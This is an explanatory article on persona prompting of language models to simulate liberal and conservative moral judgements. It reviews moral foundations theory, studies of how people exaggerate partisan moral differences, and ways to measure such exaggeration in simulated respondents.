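# Persona prompting of language models to simulate liberal and conservative moral judgements

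## What is a moral profile, and what does a persona prompt do?

Persona prompting gets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions as though it were a particular sort of person. The researcher writes an identity into the instructions, such as "You are a conservative", adds a question and records the reply. Social scientists use the technique to simulate survey respondents, and some have given these respondents the questionnaires psychologists use to measure moral concerns. Psychologists have measured, in large samples, how much the answers of real liberals and conservatives (in the American sense, people left and right of centre) differ on average. Researchers can therefore check whether simulated liberals and conservatives differ about as much as real ones do.

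Liberal and conservative personas might differ more than real liberals and conservatives do. Graham, Nosek and Haidt found in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012) that people tend to overstate the moral distance between the two groups when they try to answer as a typical liberal or conservative. Language models learn from what people write, so they may overstate it too.

### The five moral foundations

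Moral foundations theory aims to explain what people's moral judgements are about and why they vary between cultures and political camps. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed it with Craig Joseph in 2004 and then developed it with Jesse Graham. Haidt holds that moral judgements are mostly quick, automatic reactions. The theory sorts these reactions into a few kinds, called moral foundations, and holds that each culture builds its own virtues and institutions on them. The original version has five foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some papers call harm "care", loyalty "ingroup" and purity "sanctity".

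Harm and fairness concern the protection and fair treatment of individuals, so Haidt and Graham call them the individualizing foundations. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they support moral systems that tie people into larger groups and institutions. The labels are loose, and under the theory people can also care about fairness to groups.

| Foundation | Type | What it covers | Sample item |
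|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Individualizing | Sympathy, compassion, care for the weak | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Rights, justice, equal treatment | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" |
| Loyalty | Binding | Patriotism, duties to one's own group | "I am proud of my country's history" |
| Authority | Binding | Tradition, rank, social order | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" |
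| Purity | Binding | Disgust, chastity, the body as a temple | "Whether or not someone violated standards of purity and decency" |

The sample items come from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), the standard survey of the five foundations. Graham, Nosek and colleagues presented the survey in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). *Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025), a persona study from Trier University, reprints the whole questionnaire with its scoring key.

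The MFQ has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much different considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). Items that begin with "whether or not" belong to this part. In the judgements part, respondents rate their agreement with moral statements, from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each foundation has six items, three in each part. Two further items are used only to detect careless respondents. Someone who rates being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the items carefully, and researchers usually drop that person's data.

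A respondent's harm score is the average of their answers to the six harm items. Answers of 4, 5, 2, 4, 5 and 4 total 24, which gives a score of 4.0. The five scores together make up that person's moral profile, and a group's moral profile is the average of its members' profiles. Some papers score the two parts of the questionnaire separately and report ten scores.

### The liberal and conservative profiles

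In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) proposed as a first approximation that liberals value virtues based on the first two foundations, while conservatives value virtues based on all five. On that account, fairness makes up half of a liberal's morality and a fifth of a conservative's.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) provided the main evidence in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, which tested the idea in four ways. They collected ratings of moral relevance, agreement with moral statements and scenarios, and reactions to taboo trade-offs that set a sacred value against some gain, and they counted foundation-related words in religious sermons. Each time, liberals relied more on harm and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

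The group means for one of these studies appear in the 2012 paper, which used the same 2,212 participants. They were American visitors to the research website Project Implicit, and 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative.

| Foundation | Relevance, liberals | Relevance, conservatives | Judgements, liberals | Judgements, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
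| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 3.04 |

Averaged over the two parts, the liberal profile ranges from about 3.8 on fairness to 2.0 on purity, while the conservative profile ranges only from 3.2 on authority to 2.5 on loyalty. The gap on a foundation is the difference between the two groups' averages. It is widest on purity, at 1.41 points in the judgements part, and is only 0.12 points on loyalty in the relevance part.

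The two groups differ less than the slogan "two foundations against five" suggests. Conservatives give harm their highest score in the relevance part, and liberals place authority and loyalty near the middle of the relevance scale. Members of each group also differ considerably from one another. On the relevance of harm, the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from their group's average, was 0.80 for liberals and 0.95 for conservatives. Both are larger than the gap of 0.57 between the group averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conservative would score higher on harm than a randomly chosen liberal about one time in three.

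The sample is a weakness, because visitors to a psychology website are not a cross-section of the country. Graham and colleagues note that their conservatives included more people who were only slightly conservative than a representative sample would. They therefore also used answers from a national random-digit-dialling survey of 1,001 people, where most of the gaps were smaller. In the judgements part, the fairness gap was 0.32 points instead of 0.70, and the authority gap was 0.60 instead of 1.20. The national survey used a shorter questionnaire, so some of the change may come from the items. Still, whether a simulated gap is too large depends on which real gap it is compared with, and the real gaps can differ by a factor of two.

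### How well the pattern has held up

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled the studies that had used the MFQ together with a question on political self-placement. These comprised 89 samples with 33,804 participants, plus 192,870 people from YourMorals.org, the website where Haidt, Graham and their collaborators had gathered much of their data. The basic differences between liberals and conservatives still held, but the associations appeared inflated in the website data compared with the independent samples, perhaps because people who seek out a website about morality and politics care more about politics than most.

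Kivikangas is blunter in a summary written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, saying that the differences are smaller than psychologists had thought and that they shrink among people with little interest in politics. Among Black and Hispanic Americans in that group, liberals and conservatives did not differ on the foundations at all. The contrast also depends on the labels used. It lies more in the binding foundations when respondents place themselves between "liberal" and "conservative", and more in harm and fairness when the scale runs from "left" to "right". Changing "conservative" to "right-wing" in a prompt therefore changes the human answer that the model ought to match.

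More than half of those samples came from the United States. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, ran a similar analysis on 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The table gives each foundation's pooled correlation with conservative or right-wing identity, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism |
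|---|---|
| Harm | −0.15 |
| Fairness | −0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.39 |
| Purity | 0.36 |

All five correlations have the sign that the theory predicts, but they are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here about 15 percent for authority and 2 percent for harm. Being conservative therefore only weakly predicts how much a person cares about suffering. The correlations varied widely between samples, and for some foundations they were weaker in countries with more traditional values.

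The questionnaire has drawn more criticism than the political pattern. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) review studies in which the five-foundation model fitted people's answers poorly, and others in which scores from different countries were not comparable. The items meant to measure one foundation also do not always correlate well with each other. In the team's first sample, from the United States and India, the internal consistency of the original harm and fairness scales was 0.66 and 0.64, below the conventional minimum of 0.70. This affects averages over large groups less than individual scores.

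People mean at least two things by fairness: equality, which is equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which is reward according to merit or contribution. Someone can care about both. The original MFQ did not separate them, and some of its fairness items lean towards equality. One item is the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. A conservative who disagrees with it gets a lower fairness score, even if he believes strongly that people should get what they deserve.

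Atari and colleagues responded with a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which they developed with data from 25 populations. It measures six foundations, replacing fairness with equality and proportionality, and drops the relevance part, which had confused some researchers and made the scales less consistent. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. The old scale started at 0, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. The political pattern mostly carries over. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives prioritize care and, above all, equality, conservatives rate all six foundations as important, and people on both sides value proportionality.

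### How a persona prompt works

The proposal to use language models as survey respondents is usually traced to *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short backstories drawn from the records of real participants in American surveys and compared the model's answers with those of people. According to Münker's summary, they argued that a model conditioned in this way accurately emulates the distribution of answers in a variety of human subgroups. If that were true in general, such models would have many uses. Surveys are slow and expensive, while a model can answer thirty items a thousand times and then repeat the process with one word changed. Münker adds that simulated users would let social media researchers run experiments in an environment they control, which matters because platforms have restricted access to their data.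 All of this assumes that the model holds something like a conservative outlook that a prompt can elicit, and Münker regarded that assumption as largely untested.

Münker's own study shows how researchers give the MFQ to a model. The researcher puts the identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the question. Münker's reads "You are a politically and ethically Conservative", with "Liberal" or "Moderate" in the other versions. The model then receives the task, the scale with a label for each number, and a single item. It returns a number, which the program stores. Münker presented each item separately with the full instructions, so a model could not adjust its later answers to agree with its earlier ones, as a person filling in the whole form might. The researcher then averages the numbers into a profile exactly as for a human respondent.

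A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may yield a 4 one time and a 5 the next. Researchers therefore repeat the run and work with the distribution of the results. Münker surveyed twelve models 50 times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,400 completed questionnaires. One condition had no persona. A model's answers in that condition are its default moral profile, and researchers need them to tell how much a persona changes the answers.

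The example prompt that Münker prints offers six labels, from 0 to 5, but then tells the model to respond only with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prompts in the experiment had the same error, a model that followed the last instruction could never strongly disagree. That would raise the scores that should be lowest, such as a simulated liberal's score on purity.

Repeated runs of the same prompt differ only through the randomness in the model's choice of words, whereas real conservatives differ because they have led different lives and hold different views. The distribution of answers from fifty runs therefore shouldn't be read as the distribution from fifty conservatives. Münker mostly treats low variation as a good sign, since it suggests a stable representation of the ideology, but he concedes that people's moral answers also vary, both within one person over time and between people who share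 a political identity. A model that returned the same number every time would be consistent but would not reproduce this variation.

The prompt in his study is a label persona, which states only a political identity. He chose it because a bare keyword makes the model rely on whatever it already associates with the word. The alternative, closer to what Argyle and colleagues did, is a biographical persona, which describes a person, such as a 58-year-old woman in rural Ohio who drives a school bus, goes to a Baptist church on Sundays and has two grown sons. A researcher can write hundreds of different biographies, so that the simulated group varies for something like the reason that real groups do. But the researcher then has to make many decisions about which details to include, the most important being whether to state the person's politics. If the biography leaves them out, the model has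 to infer moral views from age, place and religion. If it includes them, the model's answers may depend mostly on the political label, and the other details may have little effect.

### Answering as a conservative and predicting conservatives

Prompts also differ in whether they ask for a first-order answer, which respondents give as themselves, or a second-order answer, which predicts how the members of some group would answer. This difference bears directly on the comparison with people. Graham and colleagues (2012) compared the two kinds of answer using a single pool of participants. Six possible forms combined the two parts of the MFQ with three points of view (one's own, a typical liberal's and a typical conservative's), and each participant completed four of them. For the last two points of view, the instructions were to answer as a typical member of the group "instead of selecting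 your own answers".

For people, there is a clear difference between filling in the MFQ for oneself and filling it in as a typical member of a group. A conservative answering for himself consults his own convictions, but when asked to answer as a typical conservative, he consults his beliefs about conservatives, as any other participant would.

Researchers can also put both kinds of question to a model. They can request a first-order answer with "You are a conservative. How relevant is it whether someone suffered emotionally?" and a second-order one with "How relevant would a typical conservative say it is?" With a model, though, it is much less clear that the two requests lead to different internal processes. The model has not lived as a conservative, and in both cases it draws on the same training text, which contains both conservatives' own statements of their beliefs and a great deal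 that other people have written about them. An instruction to be a conservative might bring out mainly the former or mainly the latter. Researchers cannot tell which from the form of the prompt, so they have to compare the model's answers with those real conservatives give for themselves and with those people predict conservatives will give.

The word "typical" is also ambiguous. A respondent may take it to mean the average member of the group, which is what the group's average scores measure, or the most recognisable member, who is likely to be further from the middle.

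## How far do people exaggerate the moral gap between liberals and conservatives?

When people answer the MFQ as they think a typical liberal and a typical conservative would, the gap between the two sets of answers is roughly two to three times the gap between real liberals and conservatives. This estimate comes from the 2012 experiment by Graham and colleagues, and it varies with which real people are used for comparison.

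### Earlier research on political misperception

According to Graham and colleagues, Dawes, Singer and Lemons introduced this method in 1972, when they asked partisans what "typical" members of a political group valued, which allowed a comparison with the partisans' own answers. In Judd and Park's (1993) study of beliefs about Democrats' and Republicans' issue positions, people exaggerated the other party's positions more than their own party's, and those who identified most strongly with their party exaggerated the other side's most. Robinson and colleagues (1995) and Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006) also suggested that opponents overestimate how much they disagree.

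None of this research had looked at the moral concerns behind the positions, and there was reason to doubt that people generally exaggerate the differences between groups. The psychologist Clark McCauley reviewed studies of racial, gender and occupational stereotypes in 1995 and found only weak evidence that they do. In one of his own experiments, White students estimated the characteristics of Black students mostly accurately, and their errors sometimes made the groups too similar. Graham and colleagues suspected that people hold back on such subjects to avoid looking prejudiced. People feel much less need to hide their dislikes in politics, so exaggeration seemed more likely there.

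It was less obvious who would exaggerate most. If partisans on both sides think badly of each other, moderates should be the most accurate. Research linking conservatism to closed-mindedness and greater acceptance of stereotypes implied that liberals would be the most accurate. Moral foundations theory implied that liberals would exaggerate most. Liberals who see nothing moral in loyalty, authority or purity have trouble explaining why conservatives support policies that seem to them to hurt people, and may conclude that conservatives do not care about harm.

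### The four standards of comparison

The participants were the 2,212 visitors to Project Implicit whose own scores appear in the previous section. Their median age was 28, and 62 percent were women. Only two of the six forms asked for participants' own views, so everyone who completed four forms answered at least two as a typical liberal or conservative would.

Graham and colleagues compared these predictions with four sets of real answers. They first used the average liberal and the average conservative on the website. Because the website had attracted too many slight conservatives, they also used the people who called themselves strongly liberal or strongly conservative, the two ends of the seven-point political scale. They then repeated both comparisons with the national survey of 1,001 people.

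The comparison with the extremes is a deliberately severe test. If people think typical liberals and conservatives are further apart than strong liberals and strong conservatives actually are, they almost certainly exaggerate the distance between ordinary members of the two groups.

The national survey used a shorter questionnaire, which shared four items per foundation with the website version, except on loyalty, where it shared one. For the national comparison, Graham and colleagues therefore recalculated people's predictions from the shared items alone, so the table below has two columns of predicted gaps. The table's figures are in points on the 0 to 5 scale and come from their published tables, averaged here over the relevance and judgements parts. For loyalty, the national figures cover only the relevance part.

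| Foundation | Website: real gap | Website: gap between extremes | Website: predicted gap | National: real gap | National: gap between extremes | National: predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Fairness | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Authority | 0.82 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 1.68 |
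| Purity | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.72 | 0.73 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| Average of all scores | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.49 |

### How large the exaggeration was

Participants got the direction of every difference right in both parts of the questionnaire, but they overestimated the size of the gap. Graham and colleagues pooled the two samples and found an average gap of 0.57 points between real liberals and conservatives, 0.98 between the extremes and 1.41 between the two stereotypes.

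The predicted gap exceeded the gap between the extremes on all nineteen scores that the researchers could compare, but some of the differences were small. On the purity judgements in the national sample, the predicted gap was 1.92 points and the gap between the extremes was 1.91. Few people were at the ends of the scale, and the national estimates for them have standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the true gap between the extremes could be somewhat larger than the table shows. The comparison with ordinary liberals and conservatives is much more reliable, because the standard errors there are 0.11 points or less.

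Participants exaggerated the gap on the relevance of harm only because they underestimated conservatives. Real conservatives on the website averaged 3.43 when they rated how much suffering, cruelty and similar considerations matter to right and wrong, and even strong conservatives averaged 3.23. Participants who answered as a typical conservative averaged 2.46. They slightly underestimated liberals too, with an average guess of 3.77 for the typical liberal compared with a real average of 4.00.

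Graham and colleagues also report this error as an effect size, *d* = 1.24. This kind of effect size is normally the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviations were 1.11 for the predictions and 0.95 for the real answers, and dividing 0.97 points by a figure in that range gives about 0.9. The published value is higher because the researchers calculated it from a *t* statistic, a measure of how clearly two averages differ, using a formula that gives a different result when the groups are unequal in size. They calculated their other effect sizes the same way. The effect sizes are useful for ranking the errors, but the scale points give a better idea of how large the errors were.

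Compared with the website figures, people's predictions for the typical liberal missed the real liberal averages by 0.14 points on average, while their predictions for the typical conservative missed by 0.57. This does not show that people understand liberals better, because compared with the national figures the average error was 0.56 points for liberals and 0.49 for conservatives. Liberals in the national survey cared far more about authority and purity than the website's liberals did, and far more than people predicted. They averaged 3.40 on the authority judgements, while people answering as a typical liberal averaged 2.39 on the same items. People's idea of a typical liberal is closer to the liberals who visit a psychology website than to those in the national survey.

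### Who exaggerated, and about whom

Liberals, moderates and conservatives all exaggerated the overall difference, liberals most of all. Averaged over the ten website scores, the real gap was 0.68 points, but liberals predicted 1.60, conservatives 1.07 and moderates 0.99. The next table gives the average effect sizes that Graham and colleagues calculated for each group's errors across both samples. Positive numbers mean that people set a score too high, and negative numbers mean that they set it too low.

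| What people judged | Liberals' error | Moderates' error | Conservatives' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical conservative, harm and fairness | −0.98 | −0.48 | −0.34 |
| Typical conservative, loyalty, authority and purity | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Typical liberal, harm and fairness | 0.40 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Typical liberal, loyalty, authority and purity | −0.62 | −0.17 | −0.46 |

Liberals made the largest error in each row. Their worst error was about how much conservatives care about harm and fairness, and it averaged about twice that of moderates and nearly three times that of conservatives. They were also the least accurate about themselves, crediting the typical liberal with more concern for harm and fairness, and less for the binding foundations, than real liberals reported. They underestimated liberals' concern for the binding foundations even more than conservatives did.

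Conservatives stereotyped their own side as well. They thought the typical conservative cared more about loyalty, authority and purity than real conservatives reported about themselves, and they underestimated conservative concern for harm and fairness in every comparison. Graham and colleagues suggest that people can easily think of members of their own camp who are more extreme than themselves, and may like to distinguish themselves from the camp.

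People can also predict the gap accurately while misjudging both groups' scores. Conservatives predicted a gap of 0.58 points on the relevance of harm, close to the real gap of 0.57, but they underestimated both groups' scores by about the same amount. Simulated answers can contain the same kind of error, so a measure of exaggeration has to separate errors shared by both groups' scores from errors in the gap.

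Graham and colleagues use their theory to explain the liberals' large error. They argue that liberals feel little moral force in the binding foundations and so read conservative positions as a rejection of compassion and fairness. They connect this with Chambers and Melnyk (2006), who studied opposing groups such as supporters and opponents of abortion rights. Each side thought its adversaries were out to oppose its core values, when they were mainly promoting their own. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly, because it did not measure whether liberals who feel less for loyalty or purity also misjudge conservatives more.

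### Does the result depend on who took part?

All the predictions came from visitors to one website, and the national survey cannot correct for this because its respondents gave only their own views. Graham and colleagues reply that the visitors covered the whole political range and that exaggeration appeared at all seven points of the scale. It was largest among strong liberals and smallest among moderate conservatives. To show that the site's conservatives were actually conservative, they also cite evidence that strong conservatives there favoured conservative candidates as much as strong liberals favoured liberal ones.

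Those replies make it unlikely that the exaggeration is an accident of the sample. Its size does depend on the sample, because 53 percent of the participants were liberals, who exaggerated most. If the three political groups had counted equally, the average predicted gap on the website scores would have been about 1.22 points instead of 1.34, still well above the real gap of 0.68. The claim that people imagine a gap larger than the one between the extremes is weaker for moderates and conservatives, whose predictions of 0.99 and 1.07 are about the same as the real gap of 1.00 between strong liberals and strong conservatives on the site.

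The ranking of liberals and conservatives is more sensitive to who was sampled. Graham and colleagues concede that conservatives who visit Project Implicit may live in cities or among liberals, and so may understand liberals better than other conservatives do. Social surroundings might also affect how well liberals understand conservatives. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026), a paper on political charts, reports that in the Perception Gap survey by the organisation More in Common, highly educated Democrats had a less accurate picture of Republicans, partly because their friends were more likely to share their politics.

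Later studies with other participants have mostly found the same lopsided pattern. In *Stereotypes About Compassion Across the Political Spectrum*, Scheffer, Cameron and colleagues (2022) ran three studies online and two among voters at the 2016 Iowa caucus and presidential election. Democrats and Republicans did not consistently differ in how compassionate they said they were. But participants believed that the average Democrat or liberal was more compassionate than the average Republican or conservative, and Democrats exaggerated this difference more than Republicans did.

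In one study in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption and then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green products by 1.49 standard deviations. On average, they guessed that the typical Republican opposed such products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans misjudged Democrats by only 0.24 standard deviations.

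The left tends to claim the better record on both compassion and the environment, so these two results do not show that liberals misjudge conservatives more on every subject. They do match the 2012 experiment, in which liberals were most wrong about how much conservatives care for other people. That experiment seems to have had no direct replication with the full MFQ, so its exact figures depend on a single set of predictions.

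### What people take "typical" to mean

Someone asked to describe a typical Texan might describe a rancher in a hat, even if they know that most Texans live in cities. If participants pictured the typical conservative in the same way, they could predict a wider gap than the real one without being wrong about the average conservative.

Graham and colleagues note that people may imagine a "party-line prototype", which is one reason they compared the predictions with the answers of strong liberals and strong conservatives. Since the predictions were more extreme than even those answers, they argue that the choice of word cannot explain all of the exaggeration. The comparison helps, but a prototype need not resemble any real group, even an extreme one. A strong conservative who cares strongly about authority may care less about purity. A participant who gives the most recognisably conservative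 answer to every item will therefore describe someone more consistent than almost any real conservative, and so more extreme on average.

Studies that ask about the average member of a political group give stronger evidence. In *An Ideological House of Mirrors*, Scherer, Windschitl and Graham (2015) asked how the average Republican and the average Democrat would respond. Their first study measured psychological motives related to knowledge, and their second measured motives related to threat and ideology. Republicans scored higher than Democrats on these measures, and participants exaggerated the difference. Democrats exaggerated it more than Republicans, and strong partisans more than moderate party members. Scheffer and colleagues also asked about the average member.

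Asking what share of a group holds a view also avoids the ambiguity, because respondents don't have to imagine a typical member. According to *Visualizing "We the People"*, the Perception Gap survey found that Democrats and Republicans believe nearly twice as many of their opponents hold extreme positions as really do. People also misjudge simple facts about the parties. *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which Democrats overestimated the share of Republicans earning more than $250,000 a year by a factor of 19. Respondents apparently assumed that rich Republicans are common because they are a recognisable type.

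So the exaggeration does not disappear when the question is clear. How much smaller it would be on the MFQ is unknown, because these studies measured other things. Finding out would require a study that randomly gives half its participants the word "typical" and the other half "average", with the same items and the same real scores for comparison. Until then, an unknown part of the 1.41 points may reflect how participants understood the question. Model prompts that use the same wording are ambiguous in the same way.

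### Uncertainty or hostility?

People who do not know what conservatives think may guess wrong in a systematic way, even without ill will. Puryear and colleagues, for example, asked a sample of about 700 Americans, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, what percentage of each party approved of acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. On average, participants estimated that 22.77 percent of the opposing party approved of these acts, compared with 13.18 percent of their own.

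People's estimate for their own party is also much too high. In an earlier study by the same team, participants judged seven such acts and on average called 6.60 of them immoral, which puts real approval at about 6 percent. People have little reason to slander their own party, so much of the error must come from something else. Puryear and colleagues point out that people often overestimate percentages of this kind. Hostility or partisan belief could explain something closer to the difference between the two estimates, about 10 percentage points, than to the full 17 points by which people misjudged their opponents.

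Uncertainty should have a different effect on the MFQ. Someone with no idea how a conservative would answer will probably choose something near the middle of the scale, which is 2.5. If people did this for both groups, their guesses would make liberals and conservatives look more alike than they are. Uncertainty could still explain some of the 2012 errors. The average guess for conservatives on the relevance of harm was 2.46, almost exactly in the middle, and participants may have been surer of liberals' views on suffering than of conservatives' views.

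Uncertainty does not explain other errors, in which people's guesses were further from the middle of the scale than the real averages. Real conservatives averaged 3.58 on the authority judgements and 3.04 on the purity judgements, but people guessed 4.08 and 3.74. Real liberals averaged 2.39 on the authority judgements, and people guessed 2.05. Participants must have held definite beliefs about how the two groups differ, and those beliefs were exaggerated.

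Hostility may still have produced the belief. Survey respondents sometimes say worse things about their opponents than they think, to cheer for their own side. To test this, Puryear and colleagues promised half of their participants a $0.50 bonus if their estimates came within 5 percent of the true values. Estimates for opponents fell by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The bonus was small, but the researchers cite earlier work in which larger payments made little further difference. Most people who say such things about the other party seem to believe them, at least while they are answering.

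The pattern of errors in the 2012 experiment is also evidence against simple hostility as the explanation. Liberals gave the typical conservative scores that were too high on three of the five foundations, whereas a partisan who wanted to make opponents look bad would score them low on everything. Liberals may not, however, regard a high score on authority as a compliment. Stronger evidence is that moderates, who had no side to defend, exaggerated in the same directions, and that liberals and conservatives also exaggerated when describing their own side. Graham and colleagues conclude that Americans across the spectrum share one set of moral stereotypes, and they suggest that future work examine media caricatures as a possible source.

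Hostility matters more in some other judgements, such as those about political violence. Participants in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) predicted how far a typical member of the other party would support political violence and undemocratic practices, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average they overestimated that support on every question. Condoning violence is unflattering in either party's eyes, unlike respecting authority. But dislike of the other party and a tendency to overestimate anything rare would both raise these estimates, so telling them apart requires a comparison with people's estimates for their own party.

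*Beyond Trolleyology* describes experiments in which people judged moral dilemmas as a typical liberal and a typical conservative would. The experiments separated sensitivity to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, from sensitivity to moral norms, such as the rule against killing. Each group thought its own side was more sensitive to norms, but the two groups' own judgements did not reliably differ in this respect. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences, which neither group expected. People therefore missed a real difference and imagined one that flattered their own side, whereas on the MFQ they exaggerated real differences.

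## How can exaggeration be measured and told apart from other errors?

A persona's answers can be wrong without being exaggerated. For example, a model might give everybody low scores, and a researcher who looked only at the simulated conservatives could mistake this for stereotyping of conservatives.

### Four kinds of error

The table shows invented errors alongside real averages, which are the Project Implicit visitors' scores on the relevance of harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses a standard deviation of 1 point for the real scores within each group.

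| | Liberal average | Conservative average | Gap | Within-group spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.00 | 3.43 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Level shift | 3.00 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Wrong gap | 4.28 | 3.14 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| One group misplaced | 4.00 | 2.86 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| Wrong spread | 4.00 | 3.43 | 0.57 | 0.2 |

With the level shift, the simulated conservatives are a full point away from the real ones, but the gap between liberals and conservatives is exactly right. A model that rated every consideration as less relevant than people do would make this error. With the wrong gap, the simulated conservatives are only 0.29 points off, but the gap is twice its real size. The gap is also doubled when one group is misplaced, but all of the error is then in the conservatives' ratings. With the wrong spread, both groups' averages are correct, but the simulated members of each group agree with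 one another far too much.

Real errors usually combine a level shift with exaggeration. When people answered for both groups on the relevance of harm, they placed liberals 0.23 points too low and conservatives 0.97 points too low. The average of these errors, 0.60 points, is the level shift. Subtracting it leaves liberals 0.37 points too high and conservatives 0.37 points too low, which widens the gap between them from 0.57 to 1.31 points. So more of the error about conservatives came from scoring both groups too low than from exaggerating the difference between them.

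### The exaggeration factor

The exaggeration factor is the predicted or simulated gap divided by the real one. In the 2012 experiment, the predicted gap averaged 1.41 points and the real gap 0.57 when pooled, so the factor is about 2.5. Both gaps should keep their signs, so that the factor is negative if a model reverses the real difference by making conservatives care more about harm than liberals. With absolute values, that reversal could be mistaken for an accurate or exaggerated difference.

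The factor becomes unstable when the real gap is small. On the relevance of loyalty, Graham and colleagues found a real gap of 0.12 points and a predicted gap of 0.58, which gives a factor of 4.8. On the purity judgements the factor was only 1.5, although people overestimated the gap by more points (0.71, compared with 0.46 for loyalty). The real loyalty gap has a standard error of 0.07, so it could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.26 points, and the factor could be anything above 2. Dividing the average predicted gap by the average real gap is better than averaging the factors, because one tiny real gap cannot dominate the result. For all ten website scores, dividing the averages gives 2.0, while averaging the factors gives 2.3.

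*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, uses a similar measure. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of each demographic group that answers at the high end of a scale, subtract the lowest share from the highest, and divide the model's result by the human one. This difference is never negative, so the ratio does not show whether the model has put the groups in the wrong order. They therefore also count how often the model picks the wrong group as the most extreme. They simulate only about 100 respondents per question, or around 14 for each of seven political categories, so the highest and lowest shares will differ somewhat by chance. Comparing just two groups, chosen in advance, avoids both problems.

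### The "kernel of truth" equation

The exaggeration factor measures the size of an error without explaining it. An explanation comes from four economists, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, who argue that many stereotypes begin with a real difference between groups, a "kernel of truth", and enlarge it. A simple version of their model is:

predicted average of a group = (1 + γ) × its real average − γ × the other group's real average

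γ (gamma) is the strength of the exaggeration, and at γ = 0 the predictions are accurate. The same equation can be written as the group's real average plus γ times its distance from the other group's real average, so each group's predicted average moves away from the other group by γ times the real gap.

Let C and L be the real conservative and liberal averages. If γ is the same for both groups, subtracting the liberal prediction from the conservative one gives:

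predicted gap = [(1 + γ)C − γL] − [(1 + γ)L − γC] = (1 + 2γ)(C − L)

The exaggeration factor equals 1 + 2γ, where the 2 appears because both groups move. The pooled figures give a factor of 1.41 / 0.57, or 2.47, so γ is (2.47 − 1) / 2, or about 0.74. This value is calculated from averages over many scores. The website figures alone give a γ of about 0.5, and the national ones about 1.1.

If the two groups have different values of γ, the factor is 1 plus the sum of the two, so a γ calculated from one group alone cannot distinguish exaggeration from a level shift. In the level-shift example above, conservatives have moved a point away from liberals, which gives them a γ of 1 divided by 0.57, or 1.75. Liberals have moved a point towards conservatives, so their γ is −1.75. The sum is zero and the gap is correct, but someone who calculated only the conservative value would report severe exaggeration.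 Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) have since applied the equation to language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. They write it out for Republicans only, so a level shift could affect their values of γ.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the equation on data from the 2012 experiment. Across 45 items, they used the real averages of both groups to predict what people believed about each group. If people's beliefs were accurate, only a group's own average would matter, but the other group's average mattered too. When the real liberal average on an item was one point higher, people placed conservatives 0.35 points lower, holding the real conservative average constant. The corresponding figure for beliefs about liberals was 0.21 points.

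The equation fits less well in detail. With a γ of 0.35, a one-point rise in conservatives' own average should raise people's estimate of it by 1.35 points, but the estimate rose by only 1.02. Bordalo and colleagues derive the equation as an approximation for groups whose answers are similar, so some misfit is unsurprising. On all ten website scores, people overshot by between 0.45 and 0.90 points, even though the real gaps ranged from 0.12 to 1.41. In a straight line fitted to these scores, the predicted gap is about half a point plus 1.2 times the real gap. The equation may be missing a constant like this half-point. A single γ is useful for summarizing many questions, but it predicts the gap on individual questions poorly.

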